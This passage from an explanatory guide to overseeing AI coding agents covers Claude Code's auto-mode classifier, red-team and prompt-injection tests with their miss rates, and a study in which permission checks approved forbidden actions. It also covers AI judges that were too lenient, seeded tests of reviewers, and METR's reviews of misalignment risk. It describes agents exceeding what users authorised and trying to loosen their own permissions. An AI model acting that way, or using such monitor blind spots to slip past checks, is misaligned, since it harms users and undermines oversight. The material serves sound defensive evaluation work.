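2. If no rule matches, Claude Code allows actions that only read data, and edits to most files in the project folder.
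3. Everything else, including most shell commands, goes to a classifier, a separate AI model that allows or blocks the action.
4. If the classifier blocks the action, the agent receives a notice and looks for another way to do the task.

Nearly half of Claude Code's command-line users had written very broad rules that let commands run without review. Claude Code ignores these rules while auto mode is on, because otherwise many of the commands that could do the most damage would never reach the classifier.

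The classifier works in two stages. A fast filter gives a yes or no without any reasoning, and errs towards blocking. If it flags an action, the same model examines the action again and reasons about it before deciding. Anthropic measured the effect on an earlier version:

| | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions wrongly blocked (10,000 real actions) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real actions that went beyond what the user wanted, missed (52 actions) | 6.6% | 17% |
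| Simulated attempts to leak data, missed (1,000 attempts) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

At those rates, the fast filter alone would wrongly block 170 of 2,000 harmless commands, and the full process would wrongly block 8. But the slower stage also released about one in nine of the unwanted actions that the filter had correctly flagged. The 17% figure is based on only 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

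In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks an agent to tidy up a proposed code change has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history.

The classifier receives the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and most of the agent's commands. It does not receive the agent's explanations, which might persuade it to approve something, or the output of the agent's tools, which might contain hostile instructions. When Anthropic tried including both, the classifier missed more unwanted actions. It missed the fewest when it received only the commands, but it also blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

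If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent picks one, a classifier that doesn't receive the tools' output can't distinguish whether the agent looked up the right job or guessed.

### What it blocks and when it asks a person

By default, the classifier blocks production deployments, mass deletion of cloud storage, and the irreversible destruction of files that existed before the session. It also blocks attempts by the agent to loosen its own permissions. Anthropic lets companies add their own rules, which differ in what can override them. The database company might write these:

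| Kind of rule | Example | What can override it in auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| Deny rule, which takes effect before the classifier | Delete backups | Nothing |
| Ask rule, which also takes effect before the classifier | Delete production records | An engineer's approval, each time |
| Hard block by the classifier | Send customer data outside the company | Nothing |
| Soft block by the classifier | Restart a shared server | A written exception, or a request for that exact action |

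In auto mode, the hard blocks cover actions that no request can justify, which by default means sending sensitive data outside. The classifier still has to recognise them, and the earlier version missed 5.7% of simulated leaks. Deny and ask rules don't depend on a model's judgement, but a simple rule matches only a particular wording and can miss the same command written differently. That is another reason to withhold the permission itself.

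Auto mode returns the decision to a person after the classifier has blocked three actions in a row or twenty in a session. Any allowed action resets the count of three but not the count of twenty. Suppose that every block is a separate false alarm, at the rate of 0.4%:

chance that three given actions all cause false alarms: 0.004³ ≈ 1 in 16 million

harmless actions before the twentieth false alarm: 20/0.004 = 5,000 on average

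Three blocks in a row are therefore almost certainly not a coincidence. Either the agent keeps attempting something it shouldn't, or the classifier lacks some fact about the company's systems, which Anthropic says is the usual reason for repeated blocks. Twenty blocks in a very long session, however, could be ordinary false alarms.

This fallback responds only to blocks. If the classifier allows a harmful action, neither count goes up, so no one gets a prompt about it. If an agent is working overnight with nobody to ask, Claude Code refuses the blocked action and lets the agent continue. The company would need its own alert to learn of the block before morning.

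### How well it works

In the experiment where human testers stopped 13.6% of planted dangerous commands, auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Its rate stayed level as sessions got longer, while the testers' rate fell. This is good evidence that software doesn't become less reliable during a long session as people do, at least for commands that are clearly dangerous.

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. An AI model graded each session for serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a production database. It found such harm in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode.

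Anthropic did not randomise this comparison. People who chose auto mode may have given their agents different work from people who approved each command. The comparison also covers only flagged sessions, which makes the percentages hard to interpret. Suppose that the safety systems flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions. Out of 100,000 sessions of each kind, the number with serious harm would be

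manual approval: 100,000 × 0.01 × 0.063 = 63

auto mode: 100,000 × 0.03 × 0.024 = 72

Auto mode would then be slightly worse, with the same percentages that Anthropic published. Nothing in particular suggests that the flagging rates differed this much, but the result depends on them.

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks testing the classifier with simulated attacks. Anthropic then strengthened it, mainly by giving it more information about what it was protecting, such as whether a code repository is public. Apollo tested it again on attacks Anthropic had never had access to. The classifier caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Overall, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

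The attacks that Apollo held back make this result more convincing, because Anthropic could not have tuned the classifier to them. But Anthropic warns against treating 7% as the miss rate in ordinary work, since the attacks were more malicious than anything its agent would do unprompted.

A second company, Trajectory Labs, tested whether hostile instructions in the material an agent reads could make it do harm. None of the attacks succeeded against the three Claude models the company ran in auto mode. However, this is weak evidence about auto mode, because only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with the permission checks switched off. The results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol better show what a check can add. About 19% of attacks succeeded when it ran in Codex without restrictions, compared with about 6% with Codex's own automated review. OpenAI has changed that review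 since the test.

### When nobody has stated the limits

Many harmful actions don't look dangerous. A user might ask an agent to delete old test results, meaning only their own, and the agent might delete a colleague's as well. The command looks the same whoever owns the files, so an automated classifier can block it only if it has information about whose files the user meant.

*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested the automated permission checks in Claude Code, Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code. The researchers gave each agent 128 maintenance tasks, such as restarting services or cleaning up old files, and compared its actions with a list of the targets it was allowed to change. The checks approved 13 of the 24 forbidden actions in Claude Code (54%), 28 of 35 in Qwen Code (80%) and 78 of 84 in Codex (93%).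 They also blocked between 10% and 37% of the permitted actions. The researchers found no statistically significant difference, for any of the three agents, between how often the checks blocked forbidden actions and how often they blocked permitted ones.

These percentages don't rank the products, because each check judged a different agent's actions. They are also somewhat unfair to the checks, because for 132 of the 143 forbidden actions, nothing in the user's request or the tools' output indicated that the action was off limits. Replacing the classifier with a stronger model didn't reliably help, and neither did giving it more information about the files and services involved.

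Stating the limits did help. Yang and colleagues added a short statement to each request, for example that the agent could delete only files in the development area that belonged to this user and this project. They then had the checks judge the same actions again:

| Check | Forbidden actions missed, before and after | Permitted actions blocked, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67%, then 8% | 42%, then 2% |
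| Codex | 92%, then 20–26% | 10%, then 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80%, then 20% | 29%, then 2% |

The "before" figures come from a repeat of the original test. Claude Code's check missed 13 of the same 24 actions in one run, 10 in another and 16 in a third, so an automated check can give different results for the same actions.

Stating the limits also changed what the agents did. When the agents repeated all the tasks with the limits stated, none proposed a forbidden action in 384 runs. Writing such a sentence takes almost no effort, though a real user would probably do less well, since Yang and colleagues wrote the statements from the answer key and a user may forget the limit that matters.

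Across the models that Yang and colleagues tested under a common procedure, once the limits were clear, misses fell from 9% to 2% when the classifier also received the tools' output. Without the limits, the same output did not reduce misses. For example, knowing that a file belongs to a colleague helps only if somebody has said that colleagues' files are off limits.

In the database example, stating the limits might not be enough. When a wrong connection setting sends a deletion to production, the classifier receives the same evidence that misled the engineer, so the second check has the same blind spot as the first.

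Auto mode has a rule for a similar problem with files. If the classifier can't determine which folder a forced deletion would remove, it blocks the command until the agent writes out the exact location or the user names it. The company could likewise require every deletion command to name its target database, and have each database reject commands that name a different one.

### AI models as judges of agents

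A company may also want an AI model to read an agent's records afterwards and pick out bad behaviour. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports how well two models did this. Government bodies from eight countries and the European Commission gave two agents 156 simulated tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks were plainly malicious, some were harmless but exposed the agent to hostile instructions, and others were risky because the request was vague. Human annotators and the two judge models then decided whether each agent had behaved safely.

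The larger judge model disagreed with the annotators on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the smaller one on 23% to 41%. Both tended to be more lenient than the annotators, except in Mandarin Chinese, where they were stricter. One task was to move money out of stolen accounts, and the judges classified it as harmless. In other cases, an agent began a malicious task and then paused to ask a question. The annotators counted this as a failure because the agent had partly complied, but some judges passed it because the agent hadn't finished. One judge recorded an outright refusal even though its own output stated that the agent had started the task.

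A disagreement doesn't always mean the judge was wrong, since annotators also differed over the same records. The samples were small, each test ran only once, and newer models would probably agree with people more often. The direction of the disagreements is still a concern, because a lenient judge misses failures. Disagreement was highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, so a company shouldn't assume a judge it tested in English will do as well in another language.

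The French team also noticed that the instructions asked the judges to decide whether each task was malicious, which the testers already knew. It tried a version without that question. Anyone who uses a model as a judge can leave out questions they can already answer and give the model the answers, so that it has fewer chances to get them wrong.

### Checking the check

The automated check in Claude Code has missed 7% of simulated attacks, 11% of clearly dangerous commands, 17% of real cases of an agent going too far, and 54% of actions that crossed limits nobody had stated. These figures come from separate tests, which used different versions of the check. A company that has read only that the check caught 89% of clearly dangerous commands could easily believe that it is also protected against violations of unstated limits, although the check missed more than half of those. Its engineers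 may then review the agent's actions less carefully because they expect the software to catch any mistake.

The check also has settings that people can get wrong. An administrator who writes a new list of soft blocks will discard the default ones unless the list includes the entry that keeps them. A developer's personal exception can override the organisation's soft block. If a user tells the agent not to deploy anything before a review, that instruction can disappear when Claude Code shortens a long conversation to save space. Updates also change the rules. Later versions generally allow direct changes to a project's main branch, which earlier versions blocked.

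A fault can make an automated check look much better to a company that measures only its miss rate. When Yang and colleagues gave Claude Code's check a stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, the check's misses fell from 10 of 24 to 1. But Opus 5.5 had refused all 197 requests for the slower review, and Claude Code blocks an action when it gets no answer. In a separate set of 224 permitted actions, the check wrongly blocked 134, up from 23.

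AI laboratories have this problem too. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes an outside test that found gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents.

### What remains for people

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes one way to divide the work between software and people. Detectors that read a model's internal activity form the lowest layer of monitoring. Above them are an AI model that reviews behaviour, an agent that investigates, and a further automated investigation. People then decide how to respond. Software does the reading, which makes sense given how much there is to read. But people see only what the earlier layers pass on, so they also need to carry out checks that weren't prompted by an alarm.

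Some of that work comes before the agent starts. Yang and colleagues' results suggest that whoever assigns a task should state which objects the agent may change, where they are and who owns them. Usually only the person who wants the work done knows these details. At the database company, the request might be "delete records in the test copy that were created before March and have no linked customer".

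People also have to decide on exceptions. If auto mode blocks something the engineer wanted, the engineer can authorise that one action, add a destination to the trusted list, or write a rule that allows such commands from then on. Because a permanent rule is tempting to someone in a hurry, the company could let the engineer on duty authorise single actions but require a second person to approve anything permanent.

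People must decide the answers to some questions before the classifier can apply them. The annotators in the joint exercise disagreed about whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without removing the person's identity, and whether unblocking a website is always unsafe, so they had to discuss such cases and agree on definitions. The database company will have its own questions, such as whether the agent may read customers' support messages to trace a billing fault. Once somebody with the authority has decided, the classifier can apply the decision thousands of times.

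A person also needs to look for patterns in the blocked actions. Ten blocked attempts to reach the same server may mean that the classifier is treating a company server as external. If blocks suddenly stop, someone may have added an exception that is too broad. The engineer should also read a random sample of the actions the classifier allowed, to look for ones it should have blocked.

Anthropic acknowledges that switching to auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully checks every action. It still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. The database company can follow this advice by setting ask rules for its 16 or so irreversible commands a day. The engineer then gets a prompt for each one, whether or not the classifier would have allowed it, and the classifier handles the other shell commands.

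The company should name the person who decides which actions the classifier may approve, and give that person time to find out how often the classifier is wrong. That person should be accountable for the result, since it would be unfair to blame an engineer who never saw the command.

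## Testing the oversight and deciding whether to rely on it

The company in the database example now has a list of failures, a gate for irreversible commands, a screen that names the target database, and an automated check, but it still doesn't know how often its engineer would stop a bad deletion. Learning this from real failures could take years, because only a handful of the 4,000 commands the engineer approves each year may be bad, and nobody would notice some of the misses. The company can find out within months by planting failures of its own.

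### Running a seeded test

Airport security has long used this method. Software inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real luggage and records whether the screener notices. Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers did much the same for coding agents, by displaying a dangerous command in place of an ordinary one. A company could test its own approval gate as follows:

1. Choose a severe failure from the list, preferably one that the plan relies on a reviewer to catch. "The agent deletes production records that nobody asked it to delete" is a good first choice.
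2. Build a harmless version. The approval screen shows a request to delete 4,000 invoices from production, but the "approve" button does nothing.
3. Slip it in among ordinary requests without telling the reviewer when.
4. Record whether the reviewer refuses it, and how long that takes.
5. Tell the reviewer straight afterwards. If they missed it, find out whether they didn't notice the sign, didn't understand it or didn't feel able to act.
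6. Repeat the test in busy weeks, late in long sessions and on night shifts.

The planted failure should show the reviewer exactly what a real one would. If the real screen doesn't name the database, the planted request must not name it either. Nobody could then catch the mistake, so zero would be the correct detection rate for that screen.

Engineers should know that the company runs these tests and that a miss won't count against them. Otherwise they may protect themselves by refusing anything doubtful. They also need to treat every suspicious request as real, because an engineer who ignores a real deletion, thinking it's a test, makes the company less safe.

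Suppose that over three months the company plants 40 bad deletions among 960 real requests, all of them harmless. The engineer refuses 31 of the planted requests and 12 of the real ones:

detection rate = 31/40 ≈ 78%

false-alarm rate = 12/960 ≈ 1.3%

The company needs both figures, since an engineer who refused everything would have a perfect detection rate.

Measuring the time to stop requires a different exercise. The company could let the agent delete dummy records from a decoy table and time how long somebody takes to halt it. The average can be misleading. If eight daytime drills take 5 minutes each and two night drills take 50 minutes each, the average is 14 minutes, which is much longer than the daytime drills took and much shorter than the night ones.

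Failures are rare in normal work, and that is hard to reproduce in a test. With 40 planted requests in 1,000, one request in 25 is bad. If the agent attempts five bad deletions among 4,000 requests a year, the test rate is about 30 times the natural rate, and people catch a larger share of failures when failures are more common. The 78% therefore applies only while the company keeps planting failures. If it stops after three months, the engineer will probably start to miss a larger share. The company can either continue the tests indefinitely or plant fewer failures and wait longer for a result.

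Some tests should plant the cause of a failure rather than the failure itself. For example, the company could put a wrong connection setting into an isolated copy of its systems and let the agent make the resulting mistake. This tests the automated check, the screen and the engineer together, so the company doesn't have to guess how often they miss the same mistakes.

### How many tests are enough

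Forty tests give only a rough answer. With 31 catches, the engineer's true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 62% to 88%.

A perfect score can also prove less than it seems to. A reviewer with detection rate d catches n planted failures in a row with probability d^n. To be reasonably sure that the true rate is above d, the company needs enough tests to bring that probability down to 5%:

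| Detection rate the company wants to claim | Planted failures the reviewer must catch without a miss |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5 |
| 80% | 14 |
| 90% | 29 |
| 99% | 299 |
| 99.8% | 1,497 |

The last row is the rate the company would need to justify a detection score of 2 on the radiotherapy scale, the score its planning group gave the engineer before any testing. No company will run 1,497 tests on one engineer, so it can realistically show that a person is fairly good at catching a particular failure, but hardly ever that they are nearly perfect. The results also apply only to the people tested. If one engineer catches every failure and another catches half, the company can learn little about either one's night shift from their average.

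A company can test an audit by checking whether it finds known incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of past tests that the company widened to about 481 million records after the first search missed an incident. A scan for signs of internet access selected 9.2 million of these records, which Claude then reviewed. The wider search found all four known incidents and no others as serious.

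Finding all four is reassuring, but four is a small number. A search that finds each incident only half the time would still find all four about once in 16 attempts. Anthropic also knew beforehand what these four looked like. A few dozen varied fake incidents, planted by someone outside the search team, would have given a better estimate of what the search could miss.

### Finding gaps on paper

Reviewers can also fail a seeded test because nobody is sure whose job it is to respond. Filling in Gaube and colleagues' documentation template can reveal this before the test. Users first describe the task, the AI system, the people who work with it and the organisation around them. Then, for each kind of oversight they need, they describe its purpose, tools and staff, and how those staff monitor, assess risk, decide and intervene. The three kinds are real-time checks on single outputs, systemic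 checks on patterns over time, and compliance checks on legal and contractual duties.

In their hiring example, an AI system transcribes recorded interviews and scores each applicant's suitability. Poor sound causes transcription errors, especially for applicants whose first language isn't English, and these errors can lower their scores. A hiring manager checks individual applicants, a technician monitors results for whole groups, and compliance officers judge whether reported problems are unfair.

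According to the completed form, the technician and the compliance officers are both allowed to stop the scoring and both told to use their own discretion, so each could leave a problem to the other. If one group's scores start to fall, the technician might report it and wait for a decision, while the compliance officers assume that the technician would already have stopped anything serious. The organisation could fix this by naming one person who must stop the system and setting the gap in scores at which they must do so.

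The form also shows that the hiring manager is responsible for finishing quickly, although the number of applicants already leaves little time for checks. Gaube and colleagues found a similar weakness in their air traffic control example, where the division of responsibilities between controllers and their supervisors could be unclear.

By filling in the template, the database company might find that its plan assigns an engineer during the day but nobody at night, or that the person who reviews the audit sample can report a problem but can't suspend the agent. However, the template's designers filled in the examples themselves and don't report that using it reduced harm. A completed template records what people are supposed to do, so the company still has to test whether they do it.

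### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those people should be able to understand the system's limits, interpret, disregard or override its output, and stop the system. Providers must also enable them to "remain aware" of automation bias. Under Article 26, deployers, the organisations that use the system, must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them.

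These rules do not apply yet. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, gives the start dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The official standards meant to help companies comply are also late. The standards bodies missed two deadlines in 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the year's amendments were largely cosmetic and only gave Brussels more time, though Raposo's main complaint is that the Act demands too much.

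The AI Act's duty on automation bias will be hard to enforce even after it takes effect. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that awareness is a state of mind and that the Act explicitly places the duty on the provider. Yet the deployer controls many causes of the bias, such as workload and training. Providers may just add a warning to the instructions. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that a warning shouldn't be enough, because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective.

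One bad approval would give a regulator little evidence that a reviewer had automation bias, since people without the bias also make mistakes. Laux and Ruschemeier expect that re-running the oversight as an experiment afterwards would usually cost too much. They think courts would rely on expert witnesses, who could, for instance, check the time stamps of decisions for signs of inattention.

The regulator would also have to know what the right decision was. Laux and Ruschemeier give the example of a provider that treats a selection rate for women below 80% of the rate for men as a sign of unfairness. Ten women and ten men apply, and three women and four men get interviews:

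0.3/0.4 = 75%

The result falls below the threshold, but the company could not have passed, because seven interviews cannot be split more evenly than three and four. An overseer who accepts the result may be using good judgement.

Seeded tests avoid both problems, because the company knows the right answers and collects dozens of decisions. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that testing each oversight scheme could be the "gold standard", but doubt that lawmakers would require such costly tests for every high-risk system. For the database company, 160 tests a year at three minutes each would take eight hours of an engineer's time, plus preparation. Testing the hiring system would take more work, because somebody would have to record convincing interviews with fictional applicants.

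Laux and Ruschemeier also warn that efforts to reduce automation bias can make people reject too many good outputs. A company that measures its false-alarm rate would notice this.

### Assumptions worth testing

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) monitors how the EU's own institutions handle personal data. In the EDPS's *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), it collects mistaken assumptions about human oversight, with a case for each. A company could turn several of them into tests:

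| Assumption | What happened | A test for the database company |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers are free to overrule the system | Advisers in Polish job centres could change an algorithm's classification of job seekers, but some managers discouraged or prohibited it | Plant a bad deletion in a task that a manager wants finished that day |
| Reviewers want what the oversight is for | Australian officials passed automated debt notices without proper review, under targets that put volume before accuracy | Compare detection rates in weeks with and without a release deadline |
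| The system will ask for help when it needs it | A British symptom checker failed to recognise serious conditions, including heart attacks | Give the agent an ambiguous request and see whether it asks |
| Reviewers will make up for a weak system | IBM's cancer-treatment adviser recommended unsafe treatments, and its makers had relied on doctors to catch them | Measure how often the agent fails with no reviewer at all |

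The second assumption is probably the easiest to overlook, because a reviewer can have the skill and authority to intervene and still not want to. The EDPS describes an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending. Some received recommendations from an AI system designed to reduce bias, and others from one that wasn't. The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. A company that relies on its hiring managers to correct discrimination could plant some discriminatory recommendations and see how many the managers reject.

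The EDPS recommends that an organisation treat a system as if it were making the decisions itself when people rely heavily on its suggestions. The same principle suits an untested approval gate, so until the company has measured what the engineer catches, it should plan as though the engineer catches nothing.

### METR's review of Anthropic

AI companies have to make a similar judgement about much more powerful systems. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) assesses the risk of catastrophe from misalignment, in which models pursue aims their developers did not intend. The assessment relies partly on the judgement that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities to cause harm covertly, and partly on safeguards, including software that monitors the company's own use of its models. Anthropic considers these safeguards "likely" to mitigate harm from known misalignment, but only "somewhat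 likely" to mitigate harm from pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed.

METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, reviewed this argument in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, tentatively agreed that the risk was low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

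The reviewers weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would have revealed a higher risk if there had been one. This is the problem of an unknown detection rate again. Suppose that, before reading an assessment, someone thinks there is an 80% chance that the risk is low. If the assessment would report "low" 95% of the time when that is true, and 80% of the time when it is false, then after a "low" result

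chance that the risk is low = (0.8 × 0.95) / (0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.8) ≈ 83%

The assessment has hardly changed the figure. If it wrongly gave a "low" result only 20% of the time, the same result would raise the figure to 95%.

Jurkovic and colleagues call the review relatively lightweight, and they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing and METR changed none of its conclusions.

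In November, METR had more access for a second review, which covered the risk that AI models will dangerously speed up AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In May, METR (2026) had found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that this risk was "very low".

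The most useful part of the October review for a company with an oversight plan is METR's reason for agreeing. A system that can't do much harm is safe even with poor oversight, but only until a more capable one replaces it. The database company may have had no serious incidents because its engineer is careful, because the automated check works, or because the agent has never been capable of causing one. If the company is relying on the last reason, it should say so in the plan and name the version of the agent.

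### Does oversight have to prove itself first?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies and concluded that people generally can't perform the oversight these policies require. Green also argued that the policies legitimise flawed systems. An agency can adopt a poor algorithm, promise that an official will check its decisions, and blame the official when something goes wrong. Before adopting an algorithm, Green would require agencies to justify using one at all, show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and then submit both the justification and the evidence for public approval.

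Gaube and colleagues are more hopeful. They see oversight as one of several layers of protection, and argue that it can reduce harm if organisations design it deliberately, give overseers what they need and evaluate the results. They accept much of Green's diagnosis, and cite Green when they warn that merely having overseers can create an illusion of control.

There is plenty of evidence for Green's first claim, but it goes too far as a general claim about people. Anthropic's testers approved more than 86% of planted dangerous commands. The EDPS describes a study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with an AI system's suggestions, and their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestions were wrong, whatever their experience. However, radiologists in the Swedish screening trial found more cancers with AI than without it, and players of Wauters's game caught about two thirds of the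 threats. People can be useful checks when they have visible evidence, time and regular experience of real failures.

The claim about legitimacy is harder to test, because it depends on what organisations would have done without the promise of oversight. Australia might have sent its debt notices anyway. The Uber crash in Tempe is a stronger example, since Uber relied on the operator after disabling the car's emergency braking. IBM also expected doctors to catch bad recommendations, but many doctors lacked the time or understanding to do so. These cases show that organisations sometimes use a person in place of a better system, but not how often they do it.

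Gaube and colleagues define effective oversight by the harm it prevents. But they offer no measurements showing that oversight designed with their framework prevents more harm, so their claim, though plausible, is still mostly untested.

The two sides therefore disagree mainly about what an organisation should do before it knows whether oversight works. Seeded tests weaken the objection to Green that nobody can gather evidence about oversight before a system is in use. A company can run an agent on a copy of its data for a month, with real reviewers and planted failures, before giving the agent any power to do damage. A better objection is that delay has drawbacks too. Officials and engineers also make bad decisions without AI, so an imperfect system with imperfect oversight may be an improvement.

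Green's burden of proof seems right for severe, irreversible failures, because the first one would do too much harm before anyone learned that the reviewer would miss it. It is too strict for failures that are easy to undo. For example, an agent that sometimes misfiles a support ticket can start work while the company measures how often people notice.

### The decision

The company should decide how much residual risk it will accept before it sees the test results, or it will be tempted to accept whatever risk it finds. Suppose it will accept one permanent loss of invoices in ten years, or 0.1 a year. If the agent attempts five bad deletions a year, the losses it can expect are

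at the measured detection rate of 78%: 5 × 0.22 ≈ 1.1 a year

at the low end of the range, 62%: 5 × 0.38 = 1.9 a year

The second figure is the safer one to plan with. To reach its limit through the engineer alone, the company would need a detection rate of 98%, and 149 catches in a row to demonstrate it. More training is unlikely to close a gap that large. The company has better options, in this order:

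1. **Reduce the system's powers.** The agent could lose its permission to delete production records, so that an engineer has to run those deletions. The UK AI Security Institute made a similar change when it stopped allowing internet access as standard in its cyber tests, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes.
2. **Add barriers that don't depend on anyone's attention.** The database could keep deleted invoices for seven days while software compares the remaining ones with the accounting system every night and restores any that are missing.
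3. **Do not deploy the system for that task.** The agent could still work on the test copy.

Suppose the company chooses the second option, and the nightly comparison misses 5% of wrong deletions. If the comparison is no more likely to miss the wrong deletions that the engineer approved than any others, the expected loss falls to 1.9 × 0.05 ≈ 0.1 a year, which just meets the limit. In the worst case, the engineer would approve every wrong deletion that the comparison misses. The expected loss would then be 5 × 0.05 = 0.25 a year, and the company would have to reduce the agent's powers as well. The company can test the comparison with hundreds of planted deletions in an afternoon, which it could never do with an engineer.

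The estimate of five bad deletions a year is also uncertain, because the company can count the bad commands that its gate and automated check stopped but not the ones they missed. If the decision would change at ten a year, the company should probably plan for ten.

The organization should also find out how often its engineers deleted the wrong records before it had an agent. If they did so once every two years, requiring the agent to do so no more than once every ten years may mean giving up an improvement. A stricter limit can still be justified, for example because an agent can delete far more records before anyone notices.

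### When to test again

Test results expire. The company should repeat at least the relevant tests after any of these changes:

| Change | Why the old result may no longer hold | What to test first |
|---|---|---|
| A new model | It may fail in different ways, explain its mistakes more persuasively, or be capable of harm that the old one wasn't | The automated check on recorded failures, then the approval gate |
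| A new tool or permission | It may allow failures that nobody has listed | One planted failure that uses the new tool |
| More work | Reviewers have less time for each request | The gate, at the new volume |
| An incident elsewhere | A failure that seemed unlikely has now happened to somebody | A harmless copy of that incident |

Some of these changes happen gradually, so the company needs a threshold for repeating the test. For example, it might retest whenever the number of requests per reviewer has risen by a quarter since the last test. Someone also has to be responsible for noticing changes, especially when the provider updates the model without being asked.

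Repeating every test for every update would be impractical. The company can run recorded failures through the automated check each time, since this takes almost no effort, and use its regular planted requests to detect changes in the engineer's performance. A new model could start with permission only to read production data, and get the old model's other permissions once it and its reviewers have passed the tests for the most severe failures.
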